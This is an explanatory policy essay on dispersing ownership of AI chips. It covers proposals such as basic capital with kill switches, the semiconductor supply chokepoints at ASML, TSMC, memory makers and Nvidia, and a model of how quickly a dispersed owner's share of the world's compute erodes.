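# Chip supply chokepoints and the dispersal of AI compute

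## What is compute dispersal, and how does an AI chip reach its owner?

Compute dispersal means spreading the ownership and physical possession of AI chips among many independent holders, so that no ruler or company can monopolise artificial intelligence. These holders could be citizens, co-operatives, cities, universities or small firms. Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations. Most of it is in data centres, in chips called accelerators that specialise in AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The idea of dispersal draws on several proposals for sharing the gains from AI, most of which do not involve giving anyone chips.

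The main practical objection to dispersal is that a few firms make nearly all the world's accelerators, so whoever controls their output may also control what happens to the dispersed owners.

### The case for holding machines

*Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites reports that a handful of hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre companies, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) already own most of the world's AI compute. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) asks whether that country would be ruled by the company that owns the data centre or by the AI itself, and warns that concentrated power could be the default, though not an inevitable one.

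Dispersal is an answer to that fear. Workers can stop production by striking, but they would lose that power if machines did the work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) apply this argument to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots able to take over human jobs. They suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because industry made it worthwhile to educate workers and bring them into cities, where they could organise. Without pressure from organised workers, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) would last only as long as the state kept paying people it no longer needed and firms kept obeying the state.

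Trammell and Ho rank redistribution schemes by how much control of capital, as distinct from income, each gives to citizens. Philanthropy ranks lowest. Robot-owners give because they expect one another to give, and a falling-out among them could end it. Under a basic income, citizens have only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, adds a shareholder's say over companies wherever they move, but the state exercises it. Universal basic capital gives each person assets, with the votes and dividends attached. Basic capital plus "kill switches" ranks highest. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment or structures and hold a device that could direct, shut down or even destroy them.

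This would work like a strike, except that people would withhold machines because they could no longer withhold labour. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They present it as the most extreme case of tangible control and do not say who would build the switches.

They also doubt the premise, because every developed country already supports many people whose labour the market values little, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Taxpayers keep funding this support because each expects to be punished for defecting, and the system could last indefinitely. But this precedent cannot settle what happens once almost nobody has labour to withhold. Pensioners live in societies where most other adults still work and can strike, and many of those adults have parents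 or expect to grow old. Trammell and Ho do see why someone might want a firmer guarantee than the good behaviour of the wealthy.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state should hand out capital instead of cash, which people could use to buy shares or family farms if they want security. People may save too little. The state may also be able to fit kill switches more cheaply, or at least faster, than millions of small shareholders could by demanding them. The most important reason for dispersal is that one person's holding may protect others. They compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect even unarmed neighbours from oppression. If that is right, individuals would buy too little control on their own, because part of the benefit goes to other people.

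### What the proposals would hand over

Most proposals for sharing compute would give people access to computing power, not a machine. Zhu (2023), in *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power*, proposes giving everyone in the world a set amount of free computing power, for AI research and development only. The package would include current models and datasets and would work on a mobile phone. Zhu expects the big cloud platforms to supply the infrastructure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a looser version on a podcast in May 2024, in which "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate to cancer research, as transcribed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

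Both ideas give people access to hardware that someone else owns. A slice of GPT-7's compute is a claim on the data centres that run GPT-7, and it lasts only as long as their operator honours it. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks criticises the industry's proposals generally for delivering benefits through infrastructure that the companies control, which makes citizens into customers.

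Altman has since said in an interview that his belief in basic income had weakened and that he now wanted, as Weeks quotes him, "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the interview to 30 April 2026.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published earlier that month, opts for equities. It presents its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and the one closest to collective ownership is a Public Wealth Fund, described in a passage that Gardels reproduces in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It could invest in AI companies and in the firms that adopt their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers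 and AI companies would work out together how to seed it. Citizens would thus have a stake in a fund that holds shares in companies that own or rent the chips, with several sets of managers between them and any off switch.

Later offers are similar. Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a benefit fund inside the company if stockholders approve, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) calls for a broad distribution of power and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, but does not address who should own the chips that a personal AGI would run on.

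Other proposals change who gets the money or the computing time. Larsen and colleagues propose that states auction permits to build compute and robots, then pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a narrow group would still own the capital under this plan. Goodman suggests that hyperscalers set aside "civic compute credits" in new data centres for nonprofits, local governments and schools. Europe already pools publicly owned supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and opens them to AI developers, though *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that users are still far from governing such schemes.

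The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays in favour of spreading AI while people still have economic value, comes closer to proposing dispersal itself. Its eventual aim is "a GPU in every home", and its interim aim is tools that let more groups run their own clusters. It acknowledges that this is difficult. Good GPUs are very expensive, and providers keep the cost of running a model low by pooling requests from many users, which a household machine cannot do. A co-operative or a city could also pool requests, so the economics favour mid-sized owners over single households.

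Owning compute may also be worth little. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models two automated economies. In one, compute is a fixed input to production but sets no hard limit on output, and the rent it earns falls from 64.28 to practically zero in the model's units. In the other, compute caps how much the machines can produce, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. Owning a share of compute continues to affect what people can afford only in the second economy. This result concerns income and doesn't affect the strike argument. But it implies that ownership pays best where capacity stays scarce, and scarce capacity gives its suppliers power over buyers.

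### The objection from supply

AI chips can fail, and even those that keep working become less competitive each year as newer designs do more work for the same electricity. An owner's share of total compute also shrinks whenever someone else takes a delivery. To hold their position, dispersed owners must keep buying chips from a few suppliers. Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, a personal newsletter, describes a supply chain with physical points where a small number of actors can refuse to supply, and where there is no way around a refusal in the near term. Strikers did not depend on their employers in quite this way, because they did not have to buy their labour from them. If this objection holds, a one-off distribution of chips gives owners a few years of bargaining power, after which their influence depends on what their suppliers allow.

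Gretzinger limits the claim to existing models. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, and running it takes fairly modest hardware. Scattered owners can therefore keep such models available against the wishes of a state or company. Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, and he writes that over ordinary internet links the computation effectively does not run at all. That may be too strong. The Intelligence Curse names Prime Intellect, a company that attempts training across scattered machines, as a possible way around this limit, though it gives no example at the frontier. On either view, old chips are more useful for preserving access to existing models than for keeping up with new ones.

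### From design to delivery

How much power the suppliers have depends on what a new accelerator has to pass through. Nvidia's B200 will serve as the example.

Nvidia designs the B200 chip, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures it. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's engineers send TSMC the finished circuit layout, which is turned into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

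TSMC then prints those patterns on a silicon wafer, a disc about the size of a dinner plate. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and uses a lithography machine to project the patterns onto the film. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, so the layers with the finest lines need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Because air and glass absorb EUV, the machine steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

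Lithography is one step in wafer fabrication, and the foundry repeats it for layer after layer. Between exposures, the foundry etches material away, deposits new material and alters the silicon's electrical properties, until the wafer carries a grid of processors with their wiring on top. It then tests the processors and cuts the wafer into processor dies, or logic dies. Some fail the tests, so an estimate of accelerator output based only on wafer starts will be too high. The most advanced process generations in volume use, such as TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm, are called leading-edge nodes. The figures are names for generations and no longer measure any one feature of the chip. The B200 uses a slightly older process, TSMC's 4NP.

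A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if it had only ordinary memory. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own factories. They stack memory chips and run vertical connections through the silicon, so far more data can move at once.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the packager sets them side by side on a thin layer with very dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. The B200 combines two processor dies and eight memory stacks. One missing stack delays the whole unit, and a buyer can't use the components as an accelerator until they are packaged.

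Server makers then fit the packaged accelerators to boards and add general-purpose processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. The servers go to a data centre, which must have enough electricity to run them. Google and Amazon design their chips mainly for their own use, so most of those chips are never sold on the market.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that a foundry makes the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. The designer must have the memory before packaging starts. A chip that ships on 1 May would therefore have its dies made in early January and be packaged in early March. Epoch treats these lags as uncertain ranges, and installation at the data centre adds more time.

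An interruption in supply therefore takes months to reach buyers. If a foundry stopped making dies today, finished accelerators could keep shipping for about four months, or about two if packaging stopped instead. Nvidia and AMD's inventories of parts and finished goods would extend these periods a little. Recovery would also be slow, since a supplier that relents in January cannot deliver chips from new wafers before about May.

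### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is all the accelerators in existence, and the flow is the new ones delivered in a given period. Because chips differ in performance, a common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, which equals the rated 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, an earlier accelerator. People who propose dispersing compute usually imagine dividing the stock, but chip makers control the flow.

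If dispersed owners hold a share *s* of a stock of compute *S*, and a flow *F* of new compute goes entirely to others, the dispersed owners' share falls to *s* × *S* / (*S* + *F*). For example, if they hold 2 million of 10 million H100-equivalents and others receive 10 million more, their share falls from 20% to 10%, even though they keep all their chips. Switching those chips off would then remove a tenth of the world's compute instead of a fifth, and everyone else would have more spare machines to cover the gap. A flow this large relative to the stock is plausible because production has been growing quickly. Industry estimates used by Epoch show TSMC's CoWoS capacity rising from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

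A hostile or indifferent party could weaken dispersed owners in three ways. Starving them means denying them new chips or parts. A supplier can do this without openly refusing to sell, through allocation, which is its decision about which customers get scarce output, how much and when. Putting a customer at the back of a long queue has much the same effect as refusing. Throttling them means restricting chips they have already bought, so that someone other than the owner controls the kill switch. Outbuilding them means adding so much compute of one's own that their holdings become small by comparison. A company could do this without taking any action against the owners or even knowing that they exist.

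Cutting off an owner's supply of chips requires control of a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that one or a few parties control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. The total number of accelerators depends on the binding constraint, the step that limits output at a given time. The chokepoint and the binding constraint can be different steps. For example, ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, but in a year when foundries have enough of them, a shortage of memory or packaging may limit how many accelerators are available to buy.

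## Which companies control chip supply, and which step limits output?

Six companies dominate accelerator supply: ASML in lithography; TSMC in fabrication and packaging; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in memory; and Nvidia in design. Their market shares indicate how easily a buyer could switch suppliers, but not which step limits the number of accelerators. The limiting step has been changing. Packaging and memory probably set the limit in 2025. By autumn 2026, leading-edge wafers were scarce too, and ASML was warning that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand.

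### Market shares from lithography to design

ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in October 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It also has few customers, and buyers in Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of its equipment revenue in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

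Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication on advanced nodes. Some published figures are much lower because they describe larger markets. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a 44% foundry share for TSMC in 2026, in a release about a broad market that includes mask makers and packaging companies. The 90% figure is the relevant one for accelerator buyers, because older production lines cannot make current designs.

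TSMC's two rivals at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. Zeng reports that Samsung has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla and orders for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an AI accelerator. Intel has begun volume production on its 18A process, and outside customers are still evaluating a later version. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses High NA machines, a newer kind of EUV that prints finer features, for some of its Panther Lake processors. No rival yet produces a main line of accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon in volume. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong says that every leading AI chip still runs through TSMC's factories, which is a slight exaggeration given Samsung's Groq order.

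The largest of the three HBM makers has about 57% of the market, according to 2025 figures collected by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Buyers can have fewer than three suppliers to choose from. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report that Micron was lagging on HBM4, the newest generation, while SK Hynix and Samsung were making better progress towards the speeds Nvidia wanted.

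Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the CoWoS packaging market at 90% in 2025. That share may be falling. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate that TSMC could package 120,000–140,000 wafers a month in 2026 and that outside assembly companies would add 50,000–60,000, which would leave TSMC's own lines with about 70% of the total. Some of the outside companies take overflow work from TSMC, but customers can also go to them directly, as Nvidia did with Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB, and Chiam and colleagues say that Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees for their TPU and Trainium chips.

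At the design step, one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of accelerators, according to Akimitsu. Nvidia's position differs from TSMC's because a design takes up no factory space, and Google and Amazon have already produced their own designs. A new designer still has to get wafers, memory and packaging from the same suppliers, so more designs do not by themselves increase chip output.

### How concentrated is each step?

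The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

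Akimitsu applies the index to the whole AI supply chain:

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest maker, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

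The memory score fits shares of 57%, 22% and 21%, whose squares are 3,249, 484 and 441. For packaging, Akimitsu squares TSMC's 90% and leaves out the other companies' squares, which could add at most 100 points. If TSMC's share has dropped to 70%, the packaging score would still be far above the threshold, at between 4,900 and 5,800 depending on how the other companies divide the rest.

These figures come from a single-author preprint, and some of the inputs are old. In the text, Akimitsu credits both Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge logic and the 86% share of accelerators to a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues, but a note to the table describes all the shares as 2025 figures and attributes the accelerator share to analyst estimates. The 92% also covers all of Taiwan, so Epoch's estimate of about 90% is a better guide to TSMC's share.

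The low score for cloud infrastructure may not mean that ownership of compute is already fairly dispersed. It measures revenue from cloud services, which Akimitsu calls a proxy for installed capacity. Chips that Google or Meta run for their own products earn no cloud revenue, so the index doesn't count them.

Concentration is also different from scarcity. Akimitsu gives electricity no index because no single firm dominates it, yet a new US power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. A monopolist may have spare capacity, in which case it can still refuse a buyer but loses a sale. If it has more orders than it can fill, it loses almost no revenue by turning one buyer away. A dispersed owner is therefore weakest at a step that is both concentrated and scarce.

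### What limited output in 2025?

To find which steps limit output, Epoch estimated how much of the world's supply of three components went into accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It estimated total supply at 3.2–3.5 million wafers of advanced logic (3–5 nm), about $31.6 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and 580,000–625,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging. It derived the logic figure from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, the memory figure from Micron's statements about market size, and the packaging figure from industry estimates of monthly capacity. It then shifted each total to allow for manufacturing lags.

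To estimate consumption, Epoch took the number of chips each designer sold and adjusted for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then multiplied by the silicon, memory and packaging each type of chip requires, allowing for units that fail. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and took the median.

The four designers used over 90% of the supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were probably the main bottlenecks. The designers could have obtained more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, who used most of the rest. Hardly anyone else used CoWoS or HBM, so more of either had to come from new capacity.

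This argument depends mostly on the logic figure. Packaging and memory of these kinds are made mainly for accelerators, so accelerators would use most of the supply even in a year when a tenth of the packaging lines were idle. A 90% share shows who was buying, but evidence of a shortage has to come from elsewhere, such as prices, queues and the rush to build capacity. That evidence exists for CoWoS, whose monthly capacity nearly doubled during 2025 without ending the shortage.

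Epoch had to infer chip sales from revenue, and it left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably makes its shares slightly too low. Neither problem is large enough for the 12% figure to hide a shortage of logic. Epoch also pools 3 nm, 4 nm and 5 nm production, which is a more serious limitation. A designer who needs 3 nm wafers cannot simply use a 5 nm line, so one node can run short even when total supply looks ample.

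### Has the limit moved from packaging to wafers?

Chiam and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say that AI accelerator designers converged on TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process from TSMC's 5 nm family, but its Rubin chips move to 3 nm, as do Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD had already moved to 3 nm. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were already using 3 nm for phone and PC chips.

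In their model, AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch's 12% because they cover one node instead of three and include the general-purpose processors and networking chips that surround accelerators in a server. The 2027 figure is also a forecast, and part of the rise comes from phone makers moving to 2 nm anyway. Even so, at 86%, AI companies could gain little more 3 nm capacity by displacing other buyers.

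TSMC cannot increase output quickly because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chipmaking machines stand. It has to construct new buildings before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, even while running its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity. They described CoWoS as tight but easing.

Reports from the autumn support the claim about wafers. In the third quarter, 3 nm chips brought in a third of TSMC's revenue and 2 nm chips another 8%, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), and TSMC plans to convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm. Zeng put TSMC's target for 3 nm capacity at 165,000 wafers a month. On its October earnings call, TSMC said it will build another 3 nm factory in Tainan but does not expect volume production there until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).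 A second factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. Most of this added capacity would come too late to change supply in 2027.

The easing of the packaging shortage is harder to confirm. The investors behind TrendForce's June report expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, with further improvement in 2027. A month later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise that TSMC had not confirmed, but which would suggest that the company doesn't expect a surplus.

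None of the autumn reports gives a new figure for the gap, so the June forecast may prove right. But even a 10% gap would be a shortage, and the reports suggest that packaging still matters.

TSMC has added packaging capacity. According to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimates 1.275 million CoWoS wafers for 2026, or about 106,000 a month, while analysts cited by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* expect more than 130,000 a month. The two figures may be compatible, because if capacity rose steadily from about 70,000 wafers a month in January to 140,000 in December, the average would be 105,000. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects about 227,500 a month and the analysts about 200,000. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, heard a similar figure in July but warned that packaging equipment took at least seven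 to nine months to arrive.

Demand seems to have grown with this capacity, and newer chips also take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip needs three to four times as much testing time as its predecessor and that Rubin could need up to seven times as much. Testing could therefore limit shipments even if a factory packages more chips.

Memory is also in short supply, and newer accelerators need more of it. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, and Chiam and colleagues expect HBM4 to use nearly four times as much. Le Comptoir du Hardware reports that SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030.

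Many steps in chip production are near their limits, so no single step explains total output. In June, Wei said that supply restrictions "are everywhere" (Lisa Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC gave accelerators a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Those chips would still need memory and packaging, so a dispersed owner would gain little from a new source of wafers alone.

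### How EUV machines cap growth

The supply of EUV machines also limits wafer output, and it takes longer to expand. Every leading-edge factory and maker of advanced memory needs these machines. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 and plans to raise it by 30% for 2027, to about 85. It was also considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Tom's Hardware reports that by October, ASML expected even this to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to build more in 2028.

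Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. The table below shows the growth that ASML's plans imply, starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and assuming that every machine stays in use and does equal work. The last two columns show Goldman Sachs's forecast for CoWoS.

| Year | New EUV machines | Machines in place at year end | Growth | CoWoS wafers per year | Growth |
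|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% | 1.275 million | – |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% | 2.73 million | 114% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% | 3.48 million | 27% |

ASML raises its annual output by almost half in 2026, but the number of installed lithography machines rises by only a quarter because each year's production is small compared with what chipmakers already have. Although packaging capacity, unlike lithography capacity, can more than double in a year, the two grow at nearly the same rate from 2028. This may be a coincidence, but Chiam and colleagues suggest it could be because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to have, since it has no use for packaging lines without chips to package.

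Faster machines increase the limit on output somewhat. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, should process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If all 85 machines built that year were the new model, they would do the work of about 96 current ones, and capacity would grow by 28% instead of 25%. Upgrades to older machines would add more. Chip designers can also get more computing power from each wafer, so compute can grow faster than wafer output.

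The supply of AI chips can grow faster than total wafer output for a while by taking capacity from other products. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI's share of 3 nm output rises from about 60% to 86% in one year, which would increase AI's supply by more than 40% even if TSMC made no additional wafers. This shift can't continue once AI uses nearly all the output.

Patel also estimates that making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre that runs Rubin chips occupies about three and a half EUV machines for a year. The data centre needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year. At that rate,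 the 65 machines ASML builds in 2026 could support about 19 gigawatts of new chips a year if they did nothing else, and the 110 planned for 2028 could support about 31.

The gigawatt figures depend heavily on the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour, which is a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. Older machines are slower, and working conditions differ from those used to rate a machine. But if machines did reach 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about 1.1 of them, so the figures could be too low by a factor of three. The growth rates in the table do not depend on this assumption.

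Patel predicted that lithography would become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He expected ASML to make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, but ASML is now considering making about 110 in 2028, so he underestimated how fast it would try to expand. The shortage may also come sooner than he predicted, since ASML already expects to disappoint customers in 2027.

Higher prices would do little to reduce demand for these machines. By Patel's figures, three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they support costs about $50 billion. Doubling the machines' price would add at most 2.4% to the cost of the data centre, and much less in practice because the machines last for years. Akimitsu similarly argues that when a rare mineral is a tiny part of a product's final cost, buyers have more to fear from losing their supply than from a higher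 price.

ASML also cannot make more machines quickly, even with more money. It depends on specialised suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes the most important optics and, Patel guesses, has fewer than a thousand people working on them. When a machine is finished, engineers take it apart, fly it to the customer and spend months putting it back together. The customer also needs a factory for it, which Patel says takes two to three years to build.

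## How quickly do owners lose ground when new chips go to someone else?

Slow expansion at ASML and TSMC helps dispersed owners in one way, because their share of the world's compute shrinks more slowly when few new chips arrive. But the world's stock of compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, an owner who bought nothing would lose more than 60% of their share in twelve months.

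### How an owner's share changes

Let *s* be the dispersed owners' share of the world's stock of compute, and *a* their share of the new chips delivered in a year. Let *g* be the factor by which the stock grows in that year (*g* = 2 means it doubles), and *d* the fraction of old chips that owners retire.

If the stock starts the year at *S*, it ends at *gS*. Owners still run (1 − *d*)*S* of the old chips, so new chips must make up the difference, (*g* − 1 + *d*)*S*. The dispersed owners finish the year with (1 − *d*)*sS* in old chips and *a*(*g* − 1 + *d*)*S* in new ones. Dividing their total by *gS* and rearranging gives:

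next year's *s* − *a* = ((1 − *d*) / *g*) × (this year's *s* − *a*)

As long as *a*, *g* and *d* stay the same, the owners' share of the stock therefore moves towards their share of the flow, whatever they held at the start. The gap between the two shares shrinks by the same proportion each year.

Suppose nobody retires any chips and the dispersed owners begin with 50% of the stock. If they get no new chips, *a* is zero and their share shrinks by a factor of *g* each year. At 3.3-fold yearly growth, an estimate Epoch AI has since revised, they hold about 15% after one year and 5% after two. At 1.3-fold growth, they hold about 38% after one year and 30% after two.

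Now suppose the owners get 20% of new chips. Their share of the stock starts at 50%, 30 percentage points above their share of new chips. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, that gap shrinks to about 9 points after one year and 3 after two, leaving them with 29% and then 23% of the stock. They lose most of their initial advantage within two years, though their share never falls below 20%.

Newcomers gain share by the same rule. At the same growth rate, owners who start with no chips and receive 20% of the new ones hold 14% of the stock after one year and 18% after two. A government could therefore disperse compute without taking existing chips from anyone, provided it could secure a share of new supply.

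Retiring old chips makes little difference while growth is this fast. If a year's deliveries equal 1.6 times the starting stock, owners of 50% of that stock who get no new chips fall to 19% when nobody retires any chips. If every owner retires a tenth of their starting chips, they fall to 18%. The formula assumes that all owners retire chips at the same rate, which may not hold. Owners who get no new chips might run old ones for longer because they can't replace them, or lose them sooner because they can't get spare parts.

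### How fast is the stock growing?

The 3.3-fold figure comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022, and its 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1. Across that interval, owners of 50% of compute who got no new chips would hold 12% to 19% after one year and 3% to 7% after two.

The trend describes growth in deliveries of new compute, though, while the formula uses growth in the total stock. The two growth rates converge if deliveries keep growing at a steady rate. For example, if yearly deliveries are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, the stock goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. It grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching the 2.5-fold growth of deliveries.

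Growth has slowed since 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips went on sale. The 2.6-fold figure, from a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is the year-on-year growth of the stock itself. It is the best one to use in the formula because it needs no conversion from flow to stock.

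The table applies the formula to owners who start with 50%, again assuming no chips are retired. The 1.6-fold row is a rough guess at annual growth once AI uses nearly all leading-edge wafers. It combines annual growth of about 25% in the number of EUV machines and about 30% in compute per dollar, a substitute for compute per wafer, which lacks a direct figure.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Share after 1 year, nothing new | Share after 2 years, nothing new | Share after 1 year, 20% of new chips | Share after 2 years, 20% of new chips | Months for a starved owner's share to halve |
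|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3-fold | 15% | 5% | 29% | 23% | 7 |
| 2.6-fold | 19% | 7% | 32% | 24% | 9 |
| 1.6-fold | 31% | 20% | 39% | 32% | 18 |
| 1.3-fold | 38% | 30% | 43% | 38% | 32 |

Past sales show that declines this steep are realistic. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Someone who owned all those early chips and then stopped buying would have gone from 100% of the stock to about 8% in two years. The true figure would be slightly higher, because the data leave out chips from before 2022 and some manufacturers' early sales.

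Five hyperscalers' share of the stock has also moved towards their share of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which by the formula means they took about 72% of new chips.

### How reliable are these figures?

Epoch AI has to infer chip sales, and most of the 90% intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. An error of that size would greatly affect estimates of the number of chips in the world, but it would affect estimates of growth less, because the growth rate is still right if the estimates for both years are 30% too high.

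The count also includes chips that are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. An owner with 2 million H100-equivalents running would have had 10% of the total sold, but between 12.5% and 17% of the total in use. Installation delays therefore give an owner who gets no new chips a few more months before its share of chips in use starts to fall, but the share then falls as fast as before.

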